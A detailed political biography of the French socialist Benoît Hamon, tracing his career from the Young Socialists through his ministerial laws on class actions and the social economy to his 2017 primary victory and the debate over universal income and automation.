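# Benoît Hamon: a political biography

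## Rise through the Socialist Party, 1986–2012

Benoît Hamon, born in 1967 in Saint-Renan, near Brest in Brittany, is a left-wing French politician. In the 1990s he led the Young Socialists (Mouvement des Jeunes Socialistes, MJS), the youth organisation of the Socialist Party (PS), then the main party of the French centre-left. He sat in the European Parliament from 2004 to 2009 and served as a minister under President François Hollande. In 2017 he stood for president as the PS candidate, proposing a universal income and a tax on robots, and took 6.36% of the vote. He then left the PS, founded his own party, Génération.s, and later moved to the non-profit sector, where he is president of ESS France, the national body for cooperatives, mutual societies, associations and foundations. Until 2012 he made his career almost entirely inside the PS, and the party's rules explain much of it.

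### How the party chose its leaders

The PS was a party of organised factions that met in congress every two or three years. Months beforehand, any group could publish a "contribution", a first statement of its ideas. Groups then merged or split, and those that remained submitted motions, which were full policy texts, each backed by a list of names. Members voted on the motions in their local branches. A motion's share of the vote determined, roughly in proportion, its share of seats on the National Council, which ran the party between congresses, and its claim on national posts.

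At the congress itself the faction leaders spent a night in a resolutions committee trying to write a "synthesis", a common text that would bring enough motions together to form a majority. The members elected the First Secretary, the party's leader, in a separate vote, with a run-off if nobody won outright. (That direct vote dates from 1995. Before then the party's governing body made the choice.)

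Under these rules, a faction with 15 or 20% could not run the party alone, but it had seats, people in national posts, and bargaining power on the night of the synthesis. Hamon spent most of the 2000s at or near the head of a faction of about that size.

### Student protest and the Young Socialists

In late 1986, students across France marched against a university reform by the minister Alain Devaquet, and the government dropped it. Hamon, then a 19-year-old student in Brest, took part, and the protests led him to the local PS. Accounts differ on whether he joined in 1986 or 1988, but all place it after the protests.

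In Brest he joined the supporters of Michel Rocard, who led the party's moderate wing and was prime minister from 1988 to 1991. In a 2005 interview with the political scientists Bargel and Yon, published in *Entre AJS, UNEF et MJS* (2006), he said with some irony that he and his friends had become Rocardians and put on "a little political and ideological ready-to-wear", which worked well enough for anyone with some eloquence. He joined the national team of the MJS in 1990. In 1991, with a history degree, he became an assistant to Pierre Brana, a Socialist deputy.

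The MJS had little independence at that time. François Mitterrand's supporters had taken control of it in 1975, and from then on the factions divided up its national team in proportion to their votes at party congresses. Hamon called it a "nursery" where the factions spotted promising recruits, while the student unions produced the real youth leaders. Demands for autonomy came mostly from whichever faction was losing. Bargel and Yon show that the left-wing CERES faction wanted a free MJS while it was in opposition, but asked for autonomy "under the control of the PS" once it was back in the party's majority in 1979. By then the Rocardians, who had just been defeated, had taken up the demand for autonomy.

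The MJS finally gained its autonomy through the same factional struggles. After Laurent Fabius became First Secretary in 1992, the young supporters of Lionel Jospin were in a minority. They joined the young Rocardians in what Bargel and Yon call a "putsch", creating a secretary general of the MJS to rival the party's appointed youth delegate. When Rocard took over the PS in 1993, he let the new secretary general, a Rocardian, draw up a constitution. The MJS became a legally separate association that elected its own leaders at every level and voted on its own policy texts, although the PS still paid part of its costs. Bargel and Yon date the founding congress to October 1993; other accounts put Hamon's election as president in November. Manuel Valls, then in charge of the party's communications and much later Hamon's rival, had helped him by giving him a job organising the youth movement in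 Brittany, Nancy and Lyon.

The MJS owed its independence to the First Secretary, Michel Rocard, and could lose it under his successor. Hamon's circle therefore set up a group, Nouvelle Gauche ("New Left"), which kept some distance from all the party's factions and submitted no motions to party congresses. The group also sought members at the street protests of 1993 and 1994 against public money for private schools, a lower minimum wage for the young and the Pasqua immigration laws. The MJS stayed independent after Rocard lost the party leadership in June 1994.

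The student unions were part of the same effort. In UNEF-ID, one of the main ones, the young Rocardians allied with a group that had broken with the leadership, and together they won the majority. In 1994 a member of Nouvelle Gauche founded a union for school pupils, the UNL, to compete with one close to a rival faction. Membership of the MJS reportedly rose from 500 to 3,000 under Hamon, who was 26 and also raised the age limit from 25 to 29. The figures are hard to check, but a survey of 199 delegates to the 2003 MJS congress gives some support to the idea that protest brought people in. Of those who had joined between 1993 and 1997, 48% named a student or school movement as their first political mobilisation, against 32% of those who joined in the following four years. The survey excludes anyone who had left by 2003.

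It is less clear why Hamon's presidency ended. According to some accounts, he resigned over the revelation, in September 1994, that President Mitterrand had kept up a friendship with René Bousquet, the head of the Vichy police. But Bargel and Yon give his term as 1993 to 1995 and that of his successor, Régis Juanico, as 1995 to 1997, which looks like an ordinary handover. By December 1994 Hamon was reportedly responsible for youth issues in the party's national leadership, and he advised Jospin on youth policy in the 1995 presidential campaign. The affair may have hastened his departure, but his promotion within the party would explain it just as well.

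Leaders of the Mouvement des jeunes socialistes usually left it through promotion, and its first four presidents all went on to advise ministers or the First Secretary. Bargel (2007), in *L'invention d'une tradition « militante » au Mouvement des jeunes socialistes*, describes the founders of 1993 as "apparatchiks", young men who owed their rise to their work in the party and its internal fights. Ironically, the same group emphasised that they were activists and not professionals.

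*S'attacher à la politique* (Bargel 2011), based on her later fieldwork, traces this process in three phases. Newcomers first acquire a taste for the debates and the leafleting. They then join a faction out of loyalty to the people who brought them in, and learn to enjoy the contest. In the third phase, politics crowds out their studies and their other friends, until a job in politics is the easiest one to get. The party paid for only four full-time posts at the MJS, at the minimum wage, so others lived on work as parliamentary assistants or in bodies such as the students' mutual insurer. Almost 40% of those who had sat on the MJS national bureau between 1975 and 1993 appeared in a 2007 directory of political professionals, and about half of these held elected office. The MJS gained its autonomy only at the end of that period, so it was already producing political professionals before Hamon's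 presidency gave them a better platform.

### From Aubry's office to the New Socialist Party

Hamon first ran for office in 1997, in a constituency in Morbihan, in southern Brittany, and lost in the second round. But the left won nationally, and Martine Aubry, the new employment minister, hired him. He worked on the youth jobs scheme, in which the state paid most of the wages of young people hired by public bodies and associations. He was a senior adviser from 1998 to 2000.

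The post put his old organisation in an awkward position. The MJS fully backed the youth jobs and the 35-hour week, Bargel and Yon write, but it also wanted the government to repeal the right's immigration laws, which the government did not do. Rivals further to the left attacked Nouvelle Gauche over privatisations and the Amsterdam Treaty. Its leaders began calling themselves "critical partners" of the government and concentrated on women's representation and civil unions for same-sex couples, issues on which they could be ahead of the government. Hamon left for the polling company Ipsos, where he was director of strategic planning from 2001 to 2004. He also sat on the town council of Brétigny-sur-Orge, south of Paris.

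On 21 April 2002 Jospin came third in the first round of the presidential election, behind Jean-Marie Le Pen of the far-right National Front. Hamon's group, Nouvelle Gauche, had supported the party's leadership since 1995. Within months of the defeat it broke with the leadership, and Hamon founded a faction inside the PS called the New Socialist Party with Arnaud Montebourg, Vincent Peillon and Julien Dray. At the Dijon congress in 2003 the faction's motion took about 17%, second to Hollande's. Nouvelle Gauche won 14 of the 200 full seats on the National Council. Strict proportionality would have given the whole faction about 34, so the former youth leaders held perhaps two-fifths of its seats, a large share for a group with almost no parliamentary seats.

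The faction's biggest fight was over Europe. Hamon had campaigned for the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, but in 2005 he campaigned against the proposed European constitution, which PS members had approved in an internal vote and the leadership was defending. French voters rejected it on 29 May, with about 55% against. Under the party's rules, this victory soon helped Hamon join the leadership. At the Le Mans congress that November, the New Socialist Party merged with another left-wing group that had campaigned for "no", accepted a synthesis with Hollande, and received several national secretaryships, with Hamon taking the one for Europe.

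The synthesis split the faction. Montebourg refused it, and in 2006 the remaining leaders backed different candidates for the presidential nomination, which ended the faction's joint work. Hamon gave up the Europe post in 2007, when the PS supported the Lisbon Treaty, which took over much of the rejected constitution.

### The European Parliament, 2004–2009

Throughout this period Hamon sat in the European Parliament, to which voters in eastern France had elected him in June 2004. He was a full member of the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs, a substitute on the consumer protection committee and a vice-chair of the delegation for relations with the United States. Two of his reports show both the influence a member could have there and its limits. The member in charge of a file, called the rapporteur, writes a draft, which the committee and then the full Parliament amend. In both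 of these cases, the final text was not binding.

The first concerned the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. According to *Hervorming van het IMF*, an account of the committee vote on the Dutch site Parlement.com, Hamon proposed a single IMF seat for the European Union, which the presidency of the finance ministers' council and the European Commission would hold jointly under the Parliament's supervision. The committee preferred vaguer wording about voting "as a single block", but kept much of his criticism of the Fund. Its text, the European Parliament's *REPORT on the strategic review of the International Monetary Fund* (2006), noted that African countries made up 25% of the IMF's members but held just over 4% of the votes, and that loans to sub-Saharan Africa carried an average of 114 conditions. It called for more "basic votes", which every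 member country receives equally, whatever its wealth, and suggested a trust fund to buy larger shares for the poorest countries.

The full Parliament adopted the resolution on 14 March 2006 by 529 votes to 76, as Agence Europe's *Parliament wants coherent EU representation at IMF* (2006) recorded. The lopsided score hides some losses. An adviser to the European Greens complained in Bretton Woods Project's *European Parliament weighs in on future direction of IMF* (2006) that the call for heavier basic votes and the trust fund had both gone. These were the parts that would have shifted power towards poor countries. On the single seat, on the other hand, Hamon did rather well: the final text asked governments to work towards one voting constituency, with the finance ministers' presidency and the Commission involved and the Parliament watching. That is close to his own proposal, put off to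 the longer term. He called the report "still a positive contribution", which seems fair. (The Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors the Fund, had fed ideas into the report and was not a neutral observer.)

His second report dealt with tax on savings. Under a 2003 directive, EU countries told each other about interest paid to one another's residents, so that the home country could tax it. Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg were exempt. They could keep their banking secrecy, deduct a tax at source and pass on most of the money without naming the savers. Hamon's report set a deadline of 1 July 2014 for ending that arrangement. It also widened the list of tax havens and of trusts, foundations and similar structures that the directive covered, and extended the definition of interest to more insurance contracts and structured products. The vote on 24 April 2009 was 351 to 27 with 20 abstentions,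 according to the European Parliament's *Fiscalité des revenus de l'épargne sous forme de paiement d'intérêts* (2009).

On tax, however, the national governments decide, and they must be unanimous. They had to consult the Parliament but could ignore its opinion. Parltrack's *Taxation of savings income in the form of interest payments* dates the publication of the amended directive to April 2014, five years after the vote. In October 2015 the same parliamentary committee backed a proposal to repeal the savings directive (European Parliament, 2015). Hamon had argued early for the exchange of information between tax authorities, but saying that his report brought it about would overstate its influence.

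### The Reims congress, 2008

Hamon became a national figure in the contest to succeed Hollande, who had decided to step down as First Secretary. On 28 May 2008 Hamon presented his contribution at the National Assembly with Henri Emmanuelli, a former First Secretary. The favourites were Ségolène Royal, the defeated presidential candidate of 2007, and Bertrand Delanoë, the mayor of Paris. Hamon offered himself as an alternative to both. According to La TéléLibre's *LA GAUCHE DE LA GAUCHE DU PS* (2008), he called it "ringard" (hopelessly out of date) to think that the past of European social democracy could be the future of French socialism.

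Members voted on the motions on 6 November. Royal's took about 29%, Delanoë's 25%, Aubry's 24% and Hamon's 18.5%. Hamon came fourth, but no motion was close to a majority, and any two of the top three still needed a partner for a comfortable one. The factions met in Reims a week later and negotiated through the night of 15 November without reaching a synthesis.

That night Hamon believed Aubry supported him for the leadership. "At half past two this morning, Martine was supporting my candidacy", he said in La TéléLibre's *FIN DE CONGRÈS PS #11 AVEC BENOIT HAMON* (2008), filmed around midday on the Sunday. A few hours later he had learned by text message that she was standing herself. He attributed her decision to the presidential election of 2012. This is only Hamon's account, given when he was tired and had just lost an ally. It does fit the rules, though, since without a synthesis there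 was no agreed majority candidate, and Aubry's motion had beaten his by almost six points.

He stood anyway, and his speech that day was published as *Benoît Hamon présente sa candidature au poste de Premier secrétaire* (Hamon, 2008). Lehman Brothers had collapsed two months earlier, and he used the financial crisis to argue against Socialists who wanted to work with the MoDem, François Bayrou's centrist party. He said that Bayrou wanted a constitutional ban on public deficits, which would rule out the stimulus the left was demanding, and that a left-wing programme could not survive under liberal ministers. He also criticised his own party. Barack Obama had just won the American presidency, and Hamon said that under French rules for picking leaders, Obama would have had to wait another fifteen years and lose a few elections first.

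In the members' vote on 20 November he came third with just under 23%, about four points more than his motion had received. Royal won about 43% and Aubry about 35%, and the two went through to a run-off the next day. Hamon asked his supporters to vote for Aubry, who won by 102 votes out of roughly 135,000 and became First Secretary, though Royal's camp contested the count. Hamon's supporters were the largest group left without a candidate, so they had a stronger claim than most to have decided such a close result, and Aubry had good reason to remember his endorsement.

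Aubry made Hamon the party's spokesman. His term in the European Parliament ended in June 2009, and for the next three years he served as spokesman while leading the party's left wing. Hollande won the presidency in May 2012 and made him a junior minister.

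## Minister and rebel deputy, 2012–2016

On 16 May 2012, Hamon became minister delegate for the social economy under Pierre Moscovici, the economy and finance minister. His title soon included consumer affairs too. A minister delegate prepares bills in his own field and defends them in parliament, while the senior minister remains responsible for wider policy. Hamon, the leader of the party's left wing, had therefore joined a government whose budgets he could hardly influence.

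In June, voters in a constituency around Trappes, west of Paris, elected him to the National Assembly. French ministers may not sit in parliament, so a month later his substitute took the seat. Under a 2008 constitutional reform, Hamon would get the seat back one month after leaving the government, without a new election.

### The consumer law

French lawyers and politicians had argued about class actions since the mid-1980s, and fear of American-style litigation had long delayed their introduction. Hamon told deputies in June 2013 that some firms were profiting unduly from many small losses, sometimes tens of millions of euros in all, and that a class action would return the money to consumers. Moscovici promised in the same sitting that it would create no "bounty hunters". Parliament gave the law final approval on 13 February 2014, according to the Préfecture du Puy-de-Dôme's *La loi relative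 à la consommation* (2014).

Deputies and senators then challenged the law, including its articles on class actions, before the Conseil constitutionnel. In *Décision n° 2014-690 DC* (2014), the Council struck down a national register of consumer loans but upheld the class action.

The rules are in the Journal officiel's *LOI no 2014-344 du 17 mars 2014 relative à la consommation* (2014). Only a nationally representative, state-approved consumer association could sue, and only for financial loss resulting from material damage. The loss had to come from a sale, a service or a breach of competition law. Injury and distress were outside its scope. Suppose a phone company had wrongly charged each of its customers €30:

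1. The association took the company to court with a few individual cases as examples. The judge checked that the claim was admissible and ruled on the company's liability.
2. In the same judgment, the judge defined which customers belonged to the group, what they could claim, and how long they would have to join (between two and six months).
3. Once the company had no appeals left, it paid to publicise the judgment. Customers then had to come forward, which lawyers call opting in. Those who did nothing normally got nothing.
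4. The company paid each customer who had joined. The judge settled disputed claims, and the association could enforce payment.

If the court knew exactly who had lost money and all had lost the same amount, a shortcut allowed the judge to order the company to compensate them directly, once they had accepted. In competition cases, the association had to wait for a final ruling against the company from a competition authority or court before a judge could hold it liable.

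The procedure took effect on 1 October 2014, according to the government's reply to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 73349*. Its record was poor. In *Rapport d'information sur le bilan et les perspectives des actions de groupe*, the deputies Gosselin and Vichnievsky (2020) reported 21 class actions in six years, and no firm had yet been found liable. The justice ministry counted 14 consumer cases among them, though the deputies could identify only 13. Three of the consumer cases had ended in a settlement. In the largest case, an association accused the insurer Axa and its partner Agipi of failing to honour a guaranteed rate on life insurance. It put the loss at €500 million for about 100,000 people, and after five years it was still waiting for a first hearing on the merits.

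The justice ministry attributed the low number of class actions to a slow start. The deputy head of the employers' federation MEDEF thought that good products and firms' wish to keep their customers also contributed. That is hard to reconcile with the Levothyrox case, in which Gosselin and Vichnievsky note that 4,115 people brought an ordinary joint suit over the thyroid drug, although a class action for health products had existed since 2016. People evidently wanted to sue together, but the class action procedure gave them little reason to use it. Only about fifteen associations could bring a consumer case, and they had to win every appeal before most victims heard of it. These limits came largely from the caution Moscovici had advertised. The two deputies acknowledged that the threat of a class action might have deterred some firms, an effect that a count of lawsuits would miss.

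Later official assessments were only slightly more favourable. The Sénat's *Régime juridique des actions de groupe* (2024) called the procedure a "relative failure" but noted that some cases had brought compensation. Two government departments gave the senators different totals, 35 and 32. Parliament had meanwhile extended class actions to health, discrimination, the environment and personal data, each with its own rules. By 2025 there were seven separate regimes, according to the Sénat's *Diverses dispositions d'adaptation au droit de l'Union européenne* (2025).

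A law of 30 April 2025 repealed Hamon's version of the class action and replaced all seven regimes with one. According to the ministère de la Justice's *Circulaire du 1 août 2025* (2025), a class action can now concern almost any field and any type of loss, and public prosecutors can also bring one. The basic structure of 2014 remains, since victims still have to opt in after a ruling on liability.

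The other well-known part of the consumer law dealt with insurance. Customers whose policies renewed automatically had previously had to cancel by an annual date that was easy to miss. Article 61 allowed private customers to cancel at any time after the first year, without a fee. Cancellation took effect a month after the insurer received notice, and the insurer had to refund the unused part of the premium within 30 days. For compulsory car insurance and tenants' home insurance, the new insurer handled the paperwork and had to make sure cover did not lapse. Article 54 gave people with a mortgage twelve months from signing the loan offer to replace the insurance on it, provided the lender accepted the new policy. Customers could use these rights by sending a letter, without the association or court that a class action required.

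### The social economy law

Hamon's second bill went to cabinet on 24 July 2013, after a year of consultation with the sector. A timeline by CNCRES (2016), the council of the sector's regional chambers, shows that he had moved to the education ministry and Carole Delga held his old brief by the time parliament adopted the bill on 21 July 2014. People still call it the "Hamon law", a name they also use for the consumer law, which causes some confusion.

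Until then, people had mostly defined the French social economy by legal form: cooperatives, mutual societies, associations and foundations. The Journal officiel's *LOI n° 2014-856 du 31 juillet 2014* (2014) defines it by principles as well. An organisation must have a purpose other than sharing out profits. It must be governed democratically, with the participation of members, employees and other stakeholders, whose say does not depend only on the capital they have put in. It must use most of its profits to maintain or develop its activity, and it may not distribute its compulsory reserves.

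The law's main novelty was to let ordinary commercial companies join. To do so, they must write these principles into their statutes and pursue "social utility", such as helping vulnerable people or fighting exclusion. They must also put at least half of their profits into reserves or carry them forward, and at least another fifth into a development fund until it reaches a set size. The law also gave official standing to a national chamber for the sector. ESS France, of which Hamon is now president, fills that role.

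Within this sector, the law created a stricter label for social businesses, *entreprise solidaire d'utilité sociale* (ESUS), by rewriting an older state approval for "solidarity enterprises". To qualify, a business must have social utility as its main aim, and pursuing that aim must significantly affect its finances. Its shares may not trade on a stock market. Its five best-paid people may earn on average no more than seven times the minimum wage, and the best-paid person no more than ten times. Some bodies, such as work-integration firms and homeless shelters, qualify more or less automatically.

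The label's practical value is access to money. Private investors can get a 25% income tax reduction for putting money into certain ESUS businesses, and some savings funds must place a small share of their assets in solidarity enterprises. But take-up has been slow. Fewer than 3,000 bodies held the label in November 2026, against a state target of 10,000, according to Mediatico's *Présidentielle 2027* (2026). The count comes from Mouvess, a federation of mostly ESUS businesses that was lobbying presidential candidates for more support, so it had an interest in showing that the sector was neglected. That interest is unlikely to explain so large a shortfall, though. Mouvess blames the label's obscurity and the difficulty of attracting investors to businesses that limit their profits, as the label requires.

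Employers fought hardest over another part of the law, which obliged the owner of a firm with fewer than 50 employees to tell all of them at least two months before a sale. In firms with 50 to 249 employees, the owner had to tell them by the time the works council was consulted. The government argued that healthy small firms were closing because no buyer came forward when the owner retired, and that employees might take some of them over if they knew in time. Employees could make an offer, but the owner was free to refuse it. Sales within the family and firms in insolvency proceedings were exempt. If the owner failed to tell the staff, any employee could ask a court to annul the sale.

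MEDEF and the small-business federation CGPME objected that news of a sale would leak and frighten off customers, suppliers and banks, even though the law required staff to be discreet. They also argued that no buyer could feel safe if a single employee could have the sale annulled. In July 2015 the Constitutional Council struck out annulment as a disproportionate penalty but upheld the duty to inform. A law of August 2015 then introduced a fine of up to 2% of the sale price and limited the duty to sales, excluding gifts and other transfers. Emmanuel Macron was the minister behind that law, which Hamon opposed.

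### 145 days at the education ministry

The PS lost heavily in the municipal elections of March 2014, and Hollande replaced his prime minister, Jean-Marc Ayrault, with Manuel Valls. Hamon and Arnaud Montebourg, his partner in the New Socialist Party a decade earlier, had reportedly both encouraged the choice, though Valls stood well to their right. Montebourg became economy minister, and on 2 April Hamon became minister of education. This was a large promotion, but he also inherited an unpopular reform that was already under way.

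His predecessor, Vincent Peillon, had decided in 2013 to spread the 24 weekly hours of primary school over nine half-days instead of eight. This was meant to shorten the school day, because French children attended school on few days but for long hours. Town councils had to provide activities in the freed time, and many complained about the cost and the difficulty of finding staff for 45 minutes at the end of each afternoon.

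Hamon's decree of 7 May 2014 kept the principle but loosened the timetable. For a three-year trial period, education authorities could approve local schemes with only eight half-days, as long as five of them were mornings. A town could then put all its activities into one free afternoon. It could also shorten the school week and make up the hours with shorter holidays.

This met the mayors' main practical complaint, and the reform went ahead nationwide that September. It also weakened the reform's original purpose, since a school that closed for a whole afternoon had to teach longer on the other days. Hamon saved the fifth morning, which Peillon's supporters considered essential, but in 2017 a new government let towns return to four days, and most did.

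He also had to decide the future of the "ABCD de l'égalité", a set of lessons and teacher-training materials on gender stereotypes that several hundred primary classes had tried out that year. Conservative groups claimed that schools were teaching a "gender theory", and from January 2014 some parents kept their children at home on protest days. At the end of June Hamon announced that the programme would not continue under that name. He promised to replace it with new classroom resources and training for all primary teachers on equality between girls and boys.

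Supporters of the programme accused him of giving in to a campaign built on rumours. Hamon answered that he was extending the work from a few hundred classes to every school. On paper he was, but the pilot had consisted of specific lessons in particular classes, and a general promise of training was much easier to neglect. He left office a week before the new school year began, so he had no time to show whether the promise would be kept.

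### The exit of August 2014

Hamon's time as a minister ended in a quarrel over economic policy. In January 2014 Hollande had announced a "responsibility pact" that, together with an earlier tax credit, was to cut taxes and social charges on business by about €40 billion. The government also planned to save €50 billion in public spending over three years. Its critics on the left called this austerity.

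On 14 August the statistics office reported that the economy had not grown in the first half of the year, and the finance minister halved his growth forecast. On 20 August Hollande said in an interview with *Le Monde* that he would not change course. Montebourg demanded a major shift in policy in the same newspaper on 23 August, and he attacked the German government for imposing austerity on Europe.

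Hamon was milder in that weekend's *Le Parisien*. He said the government's help to business would work only if demand revived, because firms could sell nothing to people without enough income.

On Sunday 24 August the two ministers appeared together at Frangy-en-Bresse, a village in Burgundy where Montebourg held a political fête every summer. Montebourg repeated his demand in front of the cameras and joked about sending the president a bottle of the local wine. That evening Valls's staff told reporters that Montebourg had crossed a "yellow line" and that an economy minister could not speak in such terms about his own government's policy or about a partner like Germany.

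On the morning of Monday 25 August, Valls submitted his government's resignation to Hollande, who asked him to form a new one in line with the course the president had set. Montebourg announced that afternoon that he was leaving. Hamon said he did not wish to stay either, and the culture minister, Aurélie Filippetti, also declined to continue. The new government took office on 26 August, with Macron as economy minister and Najat Vallaud-Belkacem as education minister.

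Hamon lost his post in August 2014 when the government resigned, which ended every minister's appointment, and he was not reappointed. Some accounts say that he resigned and others that Valls removed him, but neither is quite right in law. A French president can dismiss a single minister on the prime minister's proposal, as Hollande had done in 2013 with Delphine Batho, who had criticised her ministry's budget, but the government's resignation made this unnecessary.

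The order of events supports Valls's version in Montebourg's case, since the prime minister acted first, to get a team that agreed with him. For Hamon the evidence is weaker. The public rebuke on Sunday was aimed at Montebourg, the economy minister, and Hamon's own remarks were mild enough that he could perhaps have stayed if he had promised to keep quiet. He always presented his departure as a choice. Valls argued that ministers could disagree in private, but that a government with a narrow majority could not survive if its members campaigned against its main policy. This was a fair point against Hamon, who had accepted office in April knowing what that policy was.

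### With the frondeurs

Hamon regained his seat in the Assembly at the end of September 2014. A group of Socialist rebels had already formed there, and the press called them *frondeurs*, after the nobles and judges who rose against the crown in the 17th century. In April, while Hamon was a minister, 41 Socialist deputies had abstained on the government's savings plan, and about thirty abstained in the confidence vote of 16 September. Hamon's first important vote came on 21 October, when he and 38 other Socialists, including Batho and Filippetti, abstained on the revenue part of the 2015 budget, which passed by 266 votes to 245.

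The rebels wanted the government to make its help to business conditional on hiring and investment, and to move part of the money to households and local councils. The government replied that French firms had some of the lowest profit margins in Europe and would not invest or hire until those margins recovered. It rejected the word "austerity", pointing out that public spending was still rising and that the €50 billion was a reduction in planned increases. It had also promised its European partners that it would reduce the deficit.

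Both sides had a reasonable economic case. They differed partly over timing, since tax cuts for firms take years to create jobs and the economy was stagnant. The government found the rebels' political argument harder to answer. Hollande had campaigned in 2012 against austerity and "the world of finance", and voters had never endorsed the pact.

Abstaining let the rebels register dissent without bringing down their own side. It worked only as long as the government needed their votes, and in February 2015 Valls showed that he could pass a bill without them. Macron's growth bill, which among other things allowed more Sunday trading, looked likely to fail, and Hamon had said he would vote against it. Valls used Article 49.3 of the constitution, which allows a bill to pass without a vote unless deputies table a censure motion within 24 hours and an absolute majority of the Assembly supports it.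 A successful motion also brings down the government. The right tabled a motion, but the Socialist rebels did not support it, and the bill passed.

The rebels did no better inside the party. At the PS congress in Poitiers that June, Hamon backed the motion led by the deputy Christian Paul, which took about 29% against 60% for the leadership's. In the 2000s a similar share had won Hamon's faction national posts and a role in the party's negotiations, but it was of little use against a prime minister who could pass laws without a majority.

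The conflict reached a crisis over the 2016 labour bill, named after the labour minister, Myriam El Khomri. The bill gave company agreements priority over industry-wide agreements on working time, so a company could, for example, agree to pay 10% extra for overtime even where the industry rate was 25%. It also defined more precisely when a firm in difficulty could lay people off. Hamon and the other rebels argued that firms would compete by worsening conditions, and that employees afraid for their jobs would sign almost anything. The government answered that such agreements would need approval from unions representing half of the employees who had voted for the main unions, or else from a staff ballot, and that clearer rules on dismissal would make small firms less afraid to hire. The largest reformist union, the CFDT, accepted the revised bill, while the CGT led months of strikes and marches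 against it.

Valls invoked Article 49.3 on 10 May 2016. This time the rebels tried to table their own censure motion with the Greens and the Left Front. They needed signatures from 58 deputies, a tenth of the Assembly, and got 56, including Hamon's. The right's motion won 246 votes on 12 May, 42 short of a majority. Hamon did not support it, since the right thought the bill did too little for employers. In July Valls used the article again, and a second attempt at a left-wing motion also got only 56 signatures.

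Two more signatures would have forced a debate, but the government would almost certainly have survived. To bring it down, the right would have had to vote for a left-wing motion, and far more Socialists would have had to turn against their own prime minister. The rebels could deny Valls a majority, but they were too few to replace his policy with their own. The labour law came into force in August 2016, and Hamon announced his presidential candidacy the same month.

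## The January 2017 primary and the proposals on universal income and robots

Hamon declared his candidacy on 16 August 2016, challenging Hollande, the sitting president from his own party. Since 2012 the PS statutes had required an open primary to choose the left's presidential candidate, and in June 2016 the National Council set the two rounds for 22 and 29 January 2017. Many Socialists expected Hollande to enter, but he was extremely unpopular, and on 1 December he announced that he would not seek a second term. He was the first president of the Fifth Republic to make that choice. Valls declared his candidacy on 5 December and resigned as prime minister to run.

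The primary's rules suited Hamon better than those of a party congress, where only members voted and no motion he backed had ever won more than about 29%. Anyone on the electoral roll could vote in the primary by paying one euro per round and signing a statement of left-wing values. A run-off decided the winner, so there was no synthesis to negotiate. Socialist candidates needed signatures from 5% of one group of the party's representatives, such as its members of parliament, and had to promise to support whoever won.

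Seven candidates qualified. The four Socialists were Valls, Hamon, Montebourg and Peillon, the last three of whom were among the four founders of the New Socialist Party. Sylvia Pinel, François de Rugy and Jean-Luc Bennahmias came from small allied parties. Emmanuel Macron and the radical left's Jean-Luc Mélenchon both refused to take part, so the winner would still face a strong rival on each side.

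### From 11% to the nomination

A BVA poll in September 2016 put Hamon at 14%, against 44% for Valls and 31% for Montebourg, and a Harris Interactive poll in early December put him at 11%. He rose to 22% in the first days of January and to 28 or 29% by the middle of the month. Each of these polls sampled only about 500 likely voters, so differences of a few points mean little, but the upward trend is clear. The last OpinionWay poll before the vote still had Valls nine points ahead.

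The candidates debated on television on 12, 15 and 19 January. Among left-leaning viewers polled by Elabe, the share who found Hamon the most convincing rose from 27% after the first debate to 34% after the third. His main competitor for these votes was Montebourg, who had left the government with him in 2014. Montebourg campaigned on growth, protection for French industry and public investment, while Hamon proposed a universal income, a 32-hour week and legal cannabis. Hamon's rivals spent much of the campaign discussing his ideas. In *Universal basic income and a tax on robots*, written between the two rounds, Milner (2017) also singled out the universal income and shorter hours as what set Hamon apart. Valls had to defend the government's record, and his promise to abolish Article 49.3, which he had used to pass the labour law, drew a good deal of mockery.

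Hamon won the first round with 596,647 votes, ahead of Valls with 521,238 and Montebourg with 290,070. Their published shares, 36.03%, 31.48% and 17.52%, are percentages of all ballots, including 21,880 blank or spoilt ones. Hamon took 36.51% of the valid votes and Valls 31.90%. Hamon won the run-off by 1,181,872 votes to 831,871. The usual figures for that round, 58.69% and 41.31%, exclude blank and spoilt ballots. Hamon's share would be 57.78% if they were included, as they are in the published first-round shares.

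The first-round count caused a small scandal. On the morning of 23 January the organisers added about 350,000 votes to the overnight totals, yet no candidate's percentage changed. Journalists found that all seven totals had grown by almost exactly 28%, which would hardly ever happen with real returns from different polling stations. The PS first blamed a "bug" and then "human error". Critics suspected that someone had inflated the turnout, which was embarrassingly low at about 1.66 million, compared with some 2.7 million in the first round of the 2011 primary. The party never published a full set of local results, so the doubt about turnout remains. But multiplying every total by the same number could not have changed the order of the candidates, and Hamon's lead was much larger in the second round.

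Montebourg endorsed Hamon as soon as he was eliminated, but he probably did not decide the result. Hamon gained about 585,000 votes between the rounds, twice Montebourg's first-round total, so at least half of the gain came from other candidates' supporters or from new voters. Even if all of Montebourg's voters moved to Hamon, he would still have won by about 60,000 votes had they stayed at home or split evenly between the two finalists. The endorsement turned what might have been a fairly close victory into a clear one, and it left Valls with no obvious source of extra votes on the left.

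### The argument about work

Hamon argued that digital technology would destroy more jobs than it created. He therefore wanted the left to stop promising that growth would bring back full employment. Instead, it should share out the remaining work through shorter hours, give people an income that did not depend on a job, and make the owners of machines contribute to social protection. According to Riché (2026), in *Le revenu universel, de Thomas Paine à Sam Altman*, his programme drew on the writings of Utopia, a group close to the PS that followed the philosopher André Gorz. Gorz had attacked universal income in 1994, fearing that it would deepen the divide between people with secure jobs and those left with odd jobs. From 1997, he supported it as a way to free people from the market.

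Montebourg rejected the idea that work was coming to an end, and Valls thought it defeatist. But part of Hamon's case for a universal income held even if work remained plentiful. In *Mon projet* (Hamon, 2017), a plain-French version of his programme, he said the income would let people work less if their job was hard, choose a job they liked for lower pay, or spend time with their children.

The forecast rested on pessimistic research. In the best-known estimate, the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation in 2013. In 2014 the consultancy Roland Berger warned that France could lose three million jobs by 2025. Critics preferred a 2016 study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that put the share of jobs at high risk at about 9%. The pro-business think tank Fondation Concorde (2017) used that figure against Hamon.

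Most of the gap between 47% and 9% comes from the method. Frey and Osborne classified whole occupations, so if a computer could do most of a bookkeeper's work, every bookkeeper's job counted as at risk. The OECD study used the tasks that individual workers reported, and many bookkeepers also advise clients or deal with colleagues. In January 2017 France's official employment advisory council also found fewer than 10% of jobs to be highly vulnerable, but it expected about half to change substantially. These studies estimated what machines might be able to do. They could not show how many new jobs would appear, and Hamon's claim that work would become scarcer depended on that.

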